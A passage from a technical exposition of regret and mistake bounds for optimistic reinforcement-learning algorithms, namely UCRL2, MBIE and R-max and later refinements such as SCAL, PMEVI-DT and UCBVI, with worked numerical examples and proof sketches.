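3. Run extended value iteration to find a policy whose average reward, in some plausible model, is within 1/√t of the highest that any policy achieves in any plausible model.
4. Follow this policy and count how often each state-action pair occurs during the episode.
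5. When the policy calls for a pair that has already occurred as often in this episode as in all earlier ones together, end the episode and return to the first step. A pair that had never occurred before the episode may occur once.

Extended value iteration starts with u₀(s) = 0 for every state and repeats

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max_a [highest plausible reward of (s, a) + max_p Σ p(s′)uᵢ(s′)].

After i rounds, uᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could collect in i steps from s if the world were as favourable as the data allow. Without discounting, these totals keep growing, but the growth per round approaches the best plausible average reward. Jaksch and colleagues therefore stop iterating when the largest growth in any state exceeds the smallest by less than 1/√t.

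If the confidence sets for the two-state machine whose restarts succeed one time in twenty have shrunk almost to the true values, the total for Working grows by 1 in every round. The total for Down grows by 1 − 0.95ⁱ, since the machine is more likely to restart in time to earn when more steps remain. At step 10,000 the tolerance is 0.01, so the iteration stops after about 90 rounds. The two totals then differ by 19.8, which is close to the bias span of 20.

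The tolerance lets UCRL2 plan roughly while its data are poor and more precisely later. According to *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018), the tolerance serves only to save computation, and a planner with enough computing power could set it to zero.

Value iteration without discounting can fail if a policy is periodic, that is, if it returns to a state only at multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. Suppose a policy alternates between state A, which gives a reward of 1, and state B, which gives none, so the average reward is 1/2. Only the total for A grows in odd rounds, and only the total for B grows in even rounds. The difference in growth is therefore always 1, and the iteration never stops.

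UCRL2 avoids this problem because it plans optimistically. In every round, it treats one state as the best and shifts probability towards it, so every state, including the best one itself, has a positive probability of leading there. Because the agent can stay in the best state for a step, it cannot be locked into a fixed cycle. In the example, if the confidence ball has a radius of 0.2, the agent can plan to stay in A with probability 0.1, and the difference in growth shrinks by a tenth in every round.

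The argument fails if the confidence sets rule out some transitions, as interval MDPs often do. *Online Reinforcement Learning for Periodic MDP* (2022) studies a case where the state includes the position in a repeating cycle, so every policy is periodic. The remedy is to plan as if the agent stayed in its current state with a fixed probability at each step. This slows movement equally in all states, so the share of time spent in each state, and hence the average reward, stays the same.

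### When to plan again

The doubling rule in the last step of UCRL2 keeps the number of plans small. Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2 starts at most SA log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes in T steps. With three states and two actions, that is at most 122 plans in a million steps.

Planning at every step would take more computing time and could also reduce the agent's reward. Suppose two rooms each give a reward of 0.5 per step, and the walk between them takes ten steps and gives no reward. Every step in one room narrows its reward interval, so the other room soon has the higher upper limit. A single walk does not affect the long-run average reward, so an agent that plans at every step leaves for the other room after a step or two. It then returns for the same reason, and spends most of its time walking. Under the doubling rule, it stays in a room for about as long as all its earlier visits combined,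 so walking takes up a shrinking share of its time.

Planning at fixed intervals only reduces the problem. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that if each change of policy adds some regret and the agent changes policy every H steps, the total regret from these changes grows in proportion to T. To avoid this, the intervals have to get longer over time.

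The disadvantage is that mistakes also last longer. If the agent has run the machine at half speed 1,000 times and half speed looks best again, it may continue for another 1,000 runs, even if the first 100 show that another speed is better. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, measure the regret that builds up after the agent leaves an optimal policy to explore. They prove that under the doubling rule this regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps after the switch, even late in learning. The result covers UCRL2 and the KL version by Filippi and colleagues.

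Boone and Gaujal keep extended value iteration and change only the rule for ending episodes. Their rule ends an episode once a visit count has grown by a proportion that shrinks over time, rather than once it has doubled. The regret after a switch to a new episode then grows only logarithmically in MDPs where every policy visits every state, and also in other communicating MDPs if the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible. The bounds on total regret are mostly unchanged. The doubling rule is still used, for example in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026).

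### Updating one value at a time

An agent can also do less planning at each step. In *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2006) propose RTDP-IE, named after real-time dynamic programming. It uses the same equation as MBIE-EB, but after each action it updates only the value of the state-action pair just tried. If an action can lead to K states, this takes on the order of K ln A operations per step, whereas a full round of value iteration takes about SKA. A companion algorithm, RTDP-RMAX, applies the same single-pair update to R-max and leaves a pair at the maximum value until the agent has tried it m times.

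New information spreads slowly through such an agent's value estimates. If the reward at the end of a twenty-step corridor turns out to be low, the first walk changes only the last value, the next walk changes the one before it, and the value at the entrance may not change until about the twentieth walk. In the meantime the outdated values are too high, so the agent explores more than it needs to, but it does not overlook a good action. Strehl and colleagues prove the same bound on the number of mistakes as for MBIE, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof uses slightly modified algorithms, which update a value only if the update lowers it by a minimum amount.

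The researchers compared the algorithms on a problem with seven states, where the agent repeatedly chooses among six gambles and those less likely to succeed give larger rewards. The table gives how many steps each algorithm needed to collect a total reward of 15,000 and how many times it recomputed a value, averaged over 500 runs. They tuned each algorithm's exploration parameter for this task. An optimal policy needed 9,213 steps and random choice needed 90,252.

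| Algorithm | Steps, small model | Updates, small model | Steps, large model | Updates, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 12,914 | 4,406 | 10,135 | 603,513 |
| RTDP-IE | 13,075 | 5,558 | 11,042 | 4,391 |
| R-max | 12,129 | 8,761 | 11,286 | 336,384 |
| RTDP-RMAX | 13,118 | 5,618 | 11,127 | 4,438 |

The large model used up to 100 observations per pair. The small model used three for MBIE and RTDP-IE, and the value of the parameter m for the other two (six for R-max and four for RTDP-RMAX). With the large model, MBIE reached the target in 8% fewer steps than RTDP-IE but made 137 times as many updates. With the small model, MBIE made the fewest updates of the four algorithms, because it stopped planning once it had three observations of each pair. On random MDPs with 50 states and five actions, the full planners again earned more reward per step but needed much more computation.

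## Bounding the mistakes: the proofs for MBIE and UCRL2

For the slot machine, optimism limits the loss on each pull to the width of the chosen arm's interval. The proofs for MBIE and UCRL2 extend this argument to problems with many states. In these problems, the poorly known action may be many steps ahead, and an error in one transition can distort the values of distant states. MBIE's proof bounds the number of steps on which the agent's policy is clearly worse than optimal, while UCRL2's bounds the total reward lost.

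### MBIE's theorem

Take any MDP, any tolerance ε and any error probability δ, both between 0 and 1. Strehl and Littman prove that MBIE can use a trial limit m of the order of

[S + ln(SA/(ε(1 − γ)δ))] / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its policy at step t is worth at least V*(s_t) − ε from the current state s_t on all but

O( SA/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) × [S + ln(SA/(ε(1 − γ)δ))] × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

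steps. The O hides a constant factor. Without the logarithms, the number of mistakes is at most of the order of S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

A state-action pair is "known" once the agent has tried it m times. MBIE ignores all later data on a known pair, so its model changes only when the agent tries an unknown one. m must be large enough to make the estimates for known pairs accurate, and the required accuracy is high because errors accumulate. Suppose the model's rewards are off by at most τ and its transition distributions by at most τ in L1 distance. The value of any policy in the model can then be off by up to 2τ/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because putting probability on the wrong next state can affect all the reward that follows, and the other because the error recurs at every later step. The proof keeps the total error within ε/3 by setting τ = ε(1 − γ)²/6. Since the radius of the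 confidence ball shrinks as √(S/m), m has to grow as S/τ².

The proof also requires that MBIE's values never fall below the true optimal values. MBIE starts them at the highest possible value, and each round of value iteration maximises over the rewards and transition probabilities in the confidence sets. As long as those sets contain the true ones, no round can lower the values below the true optimum.

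The agent may or may not come across an unknown pair in the next H steps, where H is large enough that later rewards add less than ε/3 to the value.

- If the chance of meeting an unknown pair is below ε(1 − γ)/3, the agent is acting near-optimally. Such a meeting can cost at most 1/(1 − γ), so this possibility lowers the policy's value by less than ε/3. Cutting off the rewards after H steps costs at most another ε/3, and so do the errors on known pairs. The policy is therefore worth at least its optimistic value minus ε, and the optimistic value is at least V*(s_t).
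- If the chance is higher, the policy may be poor, but the agent has a fair chance of gaining data. Each meeting uses up one of the SAm trials that can ever count as trials of an unknown pair. Stretches of H steps with at least this chance of a meeting therefore use up all the trials after about 3SAm/(ε(1 − γ)) of them, give or take some luck.

The agent never has to work out which case it is in. It follows the optimistic policy in both.

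The bound is a product of factors from these steps. The trial limit m contributes S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), and the number of pairs to learn contributes SA. The minimum chance of a meeting contributes 1/(ε(1 − γ)), and the length H contributes 1/(1 − γ) and a logarithm. The bound does not include the diameter because the comparison always starts from the state the agent has reached, even if a mistake brought it there.

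The theorem leaves out the constants, but the proof contains enough of them for an estimate. For the factory machine with three states and two actions, let γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible value. The estimates must then be accurate to within 0.0017, which takes about 73 million trials of each state-action pair. H is 34 steps, the minimum chance of a meeting is 1/30, and the limit on mistakes is about 450 billion. The examples in the previous sections used m = 1,000, for which the theorem gives no guarantee at this tolerance.

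MBIE-EB, the version with an exploration bonus, has the same bound. Its proof splits ε into four parts instead of three because the bonus on known pairs never reaches zero, and the fourth part accounts for it.

R-max also has this bound, and even a slightly better one, because MBIE has to divide its error probability among more intervals. Strehl and Littman nevertheless argue that MBIE must be faster in some problems. In an MDP with one state, which is a slot machine, R-max pulls every arm m times, while MBIE stops pulling an inferior arm once its upper limit falls below that of a better one. The worst-case bound doesn't reflect this advantage because it doesn't depend on how much worse the inferior actions are.

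*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) generalizes the argument to any agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, as long as three conditions hold with high probability. First, the estimates are at most ε below the true optimal values. Second, they are at most ε above what the agent's policy would earn if unknown state-action pairs had their estimated values. Third, the number of changes to the estimates plus the number of visits to unknown pairs stays below a limit ζ. The agent's policy is then within 4ε of optimal on all but about ζ/(ε(1 − γ)²) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

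Strehl and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ) mistakes in some MDP. This lower bound is linear in S, while MBIE's upper bound is quadratic. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) proves a linear upper bound for a modified R-max, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms for MDPs in which each action has at most two possible next states. Szita and Szepesvári also object that earlier accuracy lemmas overlooked state-action pairs that the agent might never try m times. MBIE's proof seems to avoid this problem because it bounds the chance that the agent completes m trials and gets misleading results from them.

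### From lost reward to errors in the model

A limit on mistakes does not always give a good limit on regret. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the average-reward bounds for E3 and R-max grow as 1/ε³. If bringing the loss per step down to ε takes about 1/ε³ steps, the loss per step after T steps is about T^(−1/3), and the total is about T^(2/3). UCRL2's bound grows only as √T, apart from a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state and for all T > 1 at once,

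regret(T) ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

UCRL2 does not need to know D, which appears only in the analysis.

The proof first separates out the randomness in the rewards. An agent can receive less than the mean rewards of its actions, but by Hoeffding's inequality, this shortfall over T steps is very unlikely to exceed √((5/8) T ln(8T/δ)). The rest of the regret comes from the difference between the optimal average reward ρ* and the mean reward r̄(s, a) of each action taken. The proof sums these differences episode by episode, because the agent follows a single policy within each episode.

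When an episode's confidence set does not contain the true MDP, optimism guarantees nothing. The doubling rule prevents an episode that starts at step t from lasting more than t steps, so its loss is at most t. Even if every set failed during the first T^(1/4) steps, the total loss from episodes starting in those steps would be at most √T. The chance of failure at step t shrinks as 1/t⁶, so the chance of any failure after the first T^(1/4) steps is below δ/(12T^(5/4)).

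When the sets contain the true MDP, the average reward ρ̃ of UCRL2's policy in the optimistic model is at least ρ* − 1/√t, where 1/√t is the planning tolerance. The proof can therefore replace ρ* with ρ̃ + 1/√t, which removes the unknown optimal policy from the calculation. The remaining loss is the difference between the policy's average reward in the optimistic model and what it earns in the true MDP.

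To compare the two, the proof uses the values u(s) from extended value iteration, which are the highest total rewards possible in any plausible model over a fixed number of steps. No two states can differ in value by more than D. If they did, the agent could travel from the worse state to the better one and lose less than the difference on the way, as with the bias span. This argument requires the true MDP to be in the confidence set, since otherwise the fast route might not exist in any plausible model. It also requires a finite diameter, which rules out traps. A later section examines this as a safety assumption.

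Only differences between values matter, so the proof shifts them to lie between −D/2 and D/2 and calls the result w. In the optimistic model, the average reward is approximately the reward r̃ of the current step plus the expected change in w. Subtracting the true mean reward gives, for each step,

ρ̃ − r̄ ≈ (r̃ − r̄) + Σ [p̃(s′) − p(s′)] w(s′) + [Σ p(s′)w(s′) − w(s)],

where p̃ is the optimistic distribution and p the true one. The three terms are the error in the reward, the error in the transition probabilities, and the expected change in value under the true probabilities.

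The error terms depend on the confidence sets. Both p̃ and p lie in the same L1 ball, so they are at most two radii apart, and since no w(s′) exceeds D/2 in size, the transition error costs at most D times the radius per step. With UCRL2's radius, this is

D · √(14 S ln(2AT/δ) / N),

where N is the number of trials of the pair before the episode. The reward error is at most two reward radii and has neither the factor D nor the factor √S.

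The last term comes from changes in the value of the agent's state as it moves, not from the model. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final value minus the starting value, which is at most D. The expected changes differ from the actual ones only by chance. Each difference is at most D and averages zero whatever happened before, so over T steps the differences largely cancel. The proof bounds their sum by D√((5/2) T ln(8T/δ)) using the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sequences of this kind. Each episode adds at most D more, and the doubling rule keeps the number of episodes logarithmic in T.

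### Adding up 1/√N

The transition error shrinks as 1/√N, so the total depends on how the agent divides its T steps among the pairs. If UCRL2 updated N after every trial, the sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … over n trials of one pair would be at most 2√n. UCRL2 instead keeps N fixed during an episode, and its doubling rule ends the episode before a pair's trials can more than double. Using the old N raises the factor from 2 to √2 + 1, or about 2.41.

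The sum of √n over all pairs is largest when the agent tries them all equally often. With SA pairs and T steps, this maximum is SA · √(T/(SA)) = √(SAT). Multiplying by D√S from the transition error gives D · S · √(AT). The factor D comes from the spread of values, and one √S comes from the size of the confidence balls. The other √S and the √A come from the number of pairs.

To get a simple formula, Jaksch and colleagues enlarge each of the other terms so that it has the same form as this one. Their inequalities divide the constant as follows.

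| Source of the loss | Share of the constant |
|---|---|
| Transition errors | 12.77 |
| Reward errors | 12.77 |
| Approximate planning | 4.83 |
| Luck in rewards and transitions | 2.37 |
| Failed confidence sets | 0.71 |
| Ends of episodes | 0.06 |

The total is about 33.5, rounded up to 34. The simplification gives reward and transition errors equal shares. With ten states and a diameter of 20, the reward errors are about 60 times smaller than the transition errors, because they lack the factor D√S.

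The bound for a given T fails with probability at most δ/(4T^(5/4)). These probabilities sum to less than δ over all T from 2 upwards, so the bound holds for all these T at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and T does not have to be fixed in advance.

### The bound for ten states and ten actions

Take an MDP with S = A = 10 and D = 20, and let δ = 0.05. The bound is then

6,800 · √(10 · T · ln(20T)).

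After a million steps, the bound on regret is 88 million, but regret cannot exceed a million because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound falls below the number of steps only after about 12.1 billion of them.

Part of this time comes from the need for a small confidence radius. With D = 20, the limit on the transition error exceeds 1, the largest possible loss per step, until the radius falls below 1/20. An agent that tries all 100 pairs equally often needs about 1.4 million trials of each pair, or 140 million steps, to reach that radius. Adding up the errors from earlier steps, when the radius was wider, raises the total to about 900 million. The rest of the 12.1 billion comes from the simplifications that lead to the constant 34.

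Jaksch and colleagues also express the result as a waiting time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss per step is at most ε once T reaches

4 · 34² · (D²S²A/ε²) · ln(34DSA/(δε)).

In the example, the formula for the waiting time gives about 3 trillion steps for a loss of 0.1 per step. Using the regret bound directly gives 1.4 trillion, which is lower because the formula involves another round of simplification.

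These figures are worst-case guarantees, and UCRL2 may do far better in a particular problem. But in an MDP with only ten states, the theorem alone gives an operator no useful guarantee about the first few billion steps.

### Bad episodes and logarithmic regret

The √T bound holds however little the best policy differs from the next best. If the difference is large, the agent should eventually stop confusing them, and its regret should grow more slowly. To show this, Jaksch and colleagues call an episode ε-bad if its average loss per step exceeds ε. Let L be the total number of steps in such episodes. Restricting the earlier proof to these steps limits the regret in them to 34DS√(LA ln(T/δ)). But by definition this regret is more than εL. Both can hold only if

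L ≤ 34² · D²S²A · ln(T/δ) / ε².

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. It resembles MBIE's bound on mistakes, but it measures the loss against the optimal average reward. The regret in the bad episodes is then at most 34² · D²S²A · ln(T/δ)/ε, and the other episodes together add at most εT.

Now let g be the gap between the optimal average reward and the best average reward that any suboptimal policy achieves. An episode with a suboptimal policy will usually be g/2-bad if it lasts long enough. A short one may not be. For example, a policy that never oils a machine can earn full reward for thousands of steps before the machine seizes. For each policy π, the proof therefore defines T_π as the time after which its expected average reward stays within g/2 of its long-run value. With M(s, a) for the largest T_π among policies that take action a in state s, the theorem bounds the expected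 regret by

34² · D²S²A · ln(T)/g + 1 + Σ ⌈1 + log₂ M(s, a)⌉ · M(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs and δ is set to 1/(3T). The sum covers the short episodes. Because of the doubling rule, only a logarithmic number of them can occur for each pair before the episodes are long enough to expose a bad policy. For a fixed MDP this sum does not grow with T, so the regret eventually grows only as ln T. It can be very large, though, if some policy takes a long time to show its true average.

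The printed constant appears to be too small. The proof applies the limit on bad episodes with ε = g/2, which gives 2 · 34², but the theorem has 34². Setting δ to 1/(3T) also turns ln(T/δ) into ln(3T²), which is about 2 ln T. The leading term should therefore be about four times as large, though the rate is still logarithmic. In the ten-state example with a gap of 0.1, the larger term falls below the √T bound only after about 20 trillion steps.

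Unlike the asymptotic result of Burnetas and Katehakis, this bound applies at every T and does not require every policy to reach every state.

### When the MDP changes

The restart schedule described earlier lets UCRL2 cope with an MDP that stays fixed within each of ℓ periods, which means ℓ − 1 changes. If the diameter never exceeds D and each restart uses the error probability δ/ℓ², the regret is at most

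65 · ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) · D · S · √(A ln(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The benchmark is the policy that is optimal in each period.

The power 2/3 is a compromise between restarting often, which discards good data, and restarting rarely, which leaves the agent using outdated data for longer after a change. Suppose the agent restarts every (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps. At worst, it loses all the reward in the stretches that contain a change, which comes to about ℓ · (T/ℓ)^(2/3) = ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3). In each remaining stretch, regret grows as the square root of the stretch's length, or (T/ℓ)^(1/3). There are about ℓ^(2/3)T^(1/3) stretches, so these losses also total about ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Longer or shorter stretches would increase one of the two totals.

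In the ten-state example, the bound falls below T after 12 billion steps if it assumes no changes, but only after about 37 quadrillion if it allows for a single change. For slot machines whose payoffs change, other researchers had proved regret bounds of order √(ℓT), up to a logarithmic factor.

### A problem no algorithm can solve quickly

A loose upper bound may be the fault of the proof, the algorithm or the problem. To find out how much any learner must lose, Jaksch and colleagues construct MDPs that are hard for every algorithm. Their theorem applies to any S and A of at least 10, any D of at least 20 log_A S, and any T of at least DSA. For every algorithm there is then an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret, from any starting state, is at least

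0.015 · √(DSAT).

The values S = A = 10 and D = 20 just meet these conditions. The construction then has five pairs of states, each with a low state that earns nothing and a high state that earns 1 per step. From a high state, the agent falls back to the low one with probability 4/D = 0.2, whichever action it takes. In each low state, four actions lead to the high state with probability 0.2, except that one of these actions, in only one of the five pairs, has a slightly higher probability. The remaining actions let the agent move between the low states. To do better than average, the agent has to find the better action among 20 candidates.

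In the proof, the advantage of the better action depends on T. When T is a million steps, that action succeeds with probability 0.2004 instead of 0.2, which raises the best average reward from 0.5 to 0.5005. The agent spends about half of its steps in low states, so it can try each of the 20 candidates about 25,000 times. The standard error of each estimated probability is then about 0.0025, six times the difference the agent needs to detect. Trying fewer actions more often would give more accurate estimates, but the better action might not be among them. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same idea for slot machines, where any strategy must neglect some arm, and that arm may be the best.

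The number of candidates is proportional to SA, and the regret grows with the square root of that number. The regret also depends on the diameter D, because moves between low and high states become rarer as D grows. A given difference in the success probability then changes the average reward in proportion to D, while the smallest difference the agent can detect shrinks only as 1/√D. The unavoidable regret therefore grows as √D.

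The constant 0.015 does not follow from the proof as printed. The last line of the proof has 0.015 · √(D′kA′T), where D′ is D/4, k is S/2 rounded down, and A′ is (A − 1)/2 rounded down. This is at most a quarter of the bound in the theorem. In the example, the proof supports a regret of 150 after a million steps, while the theorem's bound is 671. This construction could not give 671, because an agent that never used the better action would lose only about 500. The error affects only the constant, and the bound still grows as √(DSAT).

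This lower bound is consistent with the logarithmic upper bound because its proof uses a different MDP for each run length. For a longer run, the better action has a smaller advantage, so the agent never has enough data to find it. In any one of these MDPs the gap is fixed, and the regret of UCRL2 eventually grows only logarithmically.

The upper bound for the example first equals T at 12.1 billion steps. At that point, the stated lower bound is about 74,000, but its proof supports only about 16,500. Even with the larger figure, the upper bound is 164,000 times the lower bound. The constants in the two bounds contribute a factor of about 2,270 to that ratio, the extra √(DS) in the upper bound a factor of 14, and the logarithm a factor of 5.

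Jaksch and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound has the right powers of S and D, and that a better algorithm or analysis could therefore remove the extra √(DS). Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) removed part of this factor in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*. For a version of UCRL2 with empirical Bernstein intervals, they prove a bound of order √(DΓSAT), up to logarithms, where Γ is the largest number of states any single action can lead to.

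## Closing the gap between the upper and lower regret bounds

UCRL2's regret bound of order D · S · √(AT) exceeds the lower bound of √(DSAT) by a factor of √(DS). Later work has shown that the lower bound has the correct exponents and that the gap came from UCRL2 and its proof. However, some of the newer algorithms reach the best possible rate only after an impractically large number of steps.

### Where the extra factor comes from

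The extra √S comes from the L1 ball, which has to cover errors for any values the next states might have, including values that are high exactly where the probabilities are overestimated. Suppose an action leads to 100 states with equal probability, and half of them are worth 20 and the other half nothing. After 10,000 trials, the observed frequencies typically lie at an L1 distance of about 0.08 from the true probabilities. If the states worth 20 were the ones with overestimated probabilities, the average next-state value would be off by about 0.8. With values fixed in advance, most of the errors cancel, and the average is typically off by only 0.1. The ratio between these two errors in the average grows as √S.

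UCRL2's proof cannot treat the values as fixed, because the agent computes them from the same data. Later proofs apply the sharper limit to the true optimal values, which are unknown but do not depend on the data. They treat the difference between the agent's values and the true ones as a separate error, which shrinks as the agent learns.

The extra √D arises because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the actual variance of the next state's value. Take a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and breaks down with probability 1/100 per step. Once down, it earns nothing and restarts with probability 1/100 per step. It averages 0.5 per step, and starting in the working state rather than the broken one is worth 50 more in the long run, so the bias span is 50. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the next state is equally likely to be either of two states whose values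 differ by 50. The variance of the next state's value is then 625. In the actual machine it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25.

A coin toss of this kind can occur in an MDP, but not at every step. It must start from a state midway between the two extremes, and half the time it ends at the bottom. A step's reward falls short of the average reward by at most 1, so by the Bellman equation no action raises the long-run value of the agent's state by more than 1 per step on average. The agent therefore needs at least 25 steps on average to get from the bottom back to the middle. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, prove more generally that, with high probability, the variances along the learner's path add up to at most the order of span × T, plus a term that grows only logarithmically with T. If every step had the worst-case variance,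 the total would be on the order of span² × T.

This matters because the error at each step is roughly √(v/N), where v is the variance of the next state's value and N is the number of trials of the chosen pair. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of these errors over T steps is at most the square root of (sum of v) × (sum of 1/N). The sum of 1/N is about SA ln T, so if the sum of v is of order span × T, the regret is of order √(span · SAT), up to logarithmic factors. This is at least as good as √(DSAT), because the span never exceeds the diameter. It is also the best possible rate, because the span and diameter differ only by a constant factor in the hard MDPs used to prove the lower bound.

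### The bias span in place of the diameter

The first improvement replaced D with the bias span. REGAL, which Peter Bartlett and Ambuj Tewari published in 2009, searches for the most favourable model among those whose bias span stays below a given limit. Its regret bound grows as span · S · √(AT). For the machine whose owner rents out the floor during restarts, with a diameter of 20 and a span of 2, this lowers the bound by a factor of ten. But REGAL requires a limit on the span in advance, and nobody has found an efficient way to perform its search.

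SCAL, by Fruit and colleagues in 2018, has the same bound and runs efficiently. After each round of extended value iteration, it adds the known limit on the span to the lowest value of any state and caps every value at the sum. Capping never makes an optimistic value too low, because if every estimate is at least the true value, the lowest estimate plus the limit is at least the lowest true value plus the limit, which no true value exceeds.

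Part of this gain needs no new algorithm. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process and Informativeness*, show that UCRL2's bound holds with a smaller quantity in place of the diameter. Their "hitting cost" counts the reward the agent misses on the way, compared with earning 1 at every step, whereas the diameter counts the steps of the slowest necessary journey. The machine with the rented floor misses 0.1 per step for 20 steps, so its hitting cost is 2, the same as its span. If all rewards are halved, however, the machine earns 0.5 when working and 0.45 during restarts. The span falls to 1, but the hitting cost rises to 20 × 0.55 = 11, because the comparison is still with a reward of 1.

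### Confidence sets that use the variance

A second group of papers went after the √D. KL-UCRL, the algorithm by Filippi and colleagues that uses KL balls, at first had only the same regret bound as UCRL2, although it did better in experiments. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* proves a bound of order

√(S · T · Σ V(s, a)) + D√T,

where V(s, a) is the variance of the next state's long-run value after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all pairs. The proof works because a distribution within a small KL distance of another can change an average only in proportion to its standard deviation. It covers only ergodic MDPs, in which every policy keeps visiting every state.

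The radius of the KL ball is still proportional to S, so the bound keeps its extra √S. The bound also sums the variances over state-action pairs instead of over the agent's actual visits, so an MDP with many coin-toss states has a large sum even if the agent rarely enters them. This probably explains why later papers disagree about the worst case. Zamir and colleagues list it as DS√(AT), the same as for UCRL2, while Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, list S√(DAT), which is correct if no variance is much larger than D.

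UCRL2B, the version of UCRL2 with empirical Bernstein intervals, removes the √D factor in all communicating MDPs but still exceeds the lower bound by √Γ, where Γ is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The extra factor arises because UCRL2B uses a separate interval for each next state and allows all of them to err in the favourable direction at once. If no action leads to more than three states, √Γ is at most about 1.7, but Γ can be as large as S.

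Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, claim to have removed both factors without any prior knowledge. Their algorithm, UCRL-V, bounds the total probability of every group of next states, and replans when the visit counts have doubled on average rather than when a single pair's count doubles. There are up to 2^S such groups, but the permitted error per group shrinks only with S². Dividing the error among all groups with the union bound would bring back the √S, so the proof must use another argument. Neither Boone and Zhang nor Zamir and colleagues include UCRL-V in their tables of earlier results, so it is safer to treat its bound as a claim.

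### Learning the differences in value

The √S disappears if the agent knows roughly how much better one state is than another, because it then only has to guard against errors in the average of those particular values. Zhang and Ji's algorithm EBF (2019) estimates these differences from the rewards the agent collects as it moves between states. If the two-state machine earns nothing during a restart of 20 steps, it collects 20 less on the way from Down to Working than it would have at the average reward, so Working is worth about 20 more than Down. EBF was the first algorithm with a regret of order √(span · SAT). However, it needs an upper bound on the span in advance, and each planning step involves an optimization problem for which there is no efficient method.

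Boone and Zhang's PMEVI-DT (projected mitigated extended value iteration with the doubling trick) needs neither. It estimates differences in value much as EBF does, which gives it a set of plausible bias functions. It then makes two changes to each round of extended value iteration.

- Mitigation puts a cap on optimism. The average next-state value may exceed the average under the observed frequencies only by a margin based on the variance. Finding the exact margin would mean maximising a variance over all plausible bias functions, which is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm uses a larger margin that it can compute quickly.
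- Projection lowers the values until they form a plausible bias function. For each state, the algorithm uses linear programming to find the highest value that does not exceed the current one and respects all the estimated differences.

PMEVI-DT can make these changes to UCRL2, KL-UCRL or UCRL2B, and the choice of confidence set hardly affects its bound. In place of prior knowledge it assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5), which is true of any MDP once the run is long enough. A span of 20 requires 3.2 million steps. For spans within this limit, the regret is of order

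√(span · SAT) + span · S^(5/2) · A^(3/2) · T^(9/20),

up to logarithms.

For very long runs, the first term dominates and matches the lower bound. But the second term grows as T^(9/20), almost as fast as √T, so its ratio to the first falls only as T^(−1/20). Halving that ratio takes about a million times as many steps. The burn-in, the number of steps before a bound reaches the best possible rate, is span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. With a span of 2, ten states and ten actions, that is about 10⁶³ steps.

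Estimating the differences takes a long time too. With δ = 0.05 and a run of a million steps, the algorithm assumes that the span is at most 15.8. Even with no regret, it would need about 5,800 trips between two states before the margin of error on their difference fell below that bound. Boone and Zhang's experimental results are consistent with this. On a five-state version of RiverSwim, a test problem in which the agent swims against a current towards a large reward, the new planning step had almost no effect, because most of the regret arose before the agent had any useful estimates. In a three-state version, early regret fell sharply when the researchers gave the algorithm a rough figure for how much better the upstream states were.

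### Learning in episodes

Researchers had already dealt with burn-in in episodic learning, an easier setting in which the agent starts afresh after every H steps and regret compares each episode with the best possible one. The reset gets the agent out of any bad state, so neither the diameter nor the span appears in the bounds. Chi and colleagues describe the version in which the transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps. Over K episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(SAH³K), or of HK if that is smaller, since the total reward cannot exceed HK.

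In 2017, Azar and colleagues' UCBVI ("upper confidence bound value iteration") became the first algorithm to reach this rate. It plans with the observed frequencies and adds a bonus based on the variance, so it resembles MBIE-EB with a sharper bonus. Its regret is of order √(SAH³K) + H³S²A. The first term exceeds the second only after S³AH³ episodes. With ten states, ten actions and 20 steps per episode, that is 80 million episodes, while the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that starts showing progress after about 2,000.

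MVP ("monotonic value propagation") removes the second term. It recomputes its estimates only when some count reaches a power of two, so each transition distribution has at most about log₂ K different estimates in the whole run, and the proof has far fewer combinations of estimates to cover. MVP also uses a bonus that cannot fall faster than the estimated average next-state value rises. A bonus based on variance might fall faster, because raising the value of a poor next state brings the values closer together and reduces their variance. An optimistic estimate at one step could then produce an estimate that is too low at the step before.

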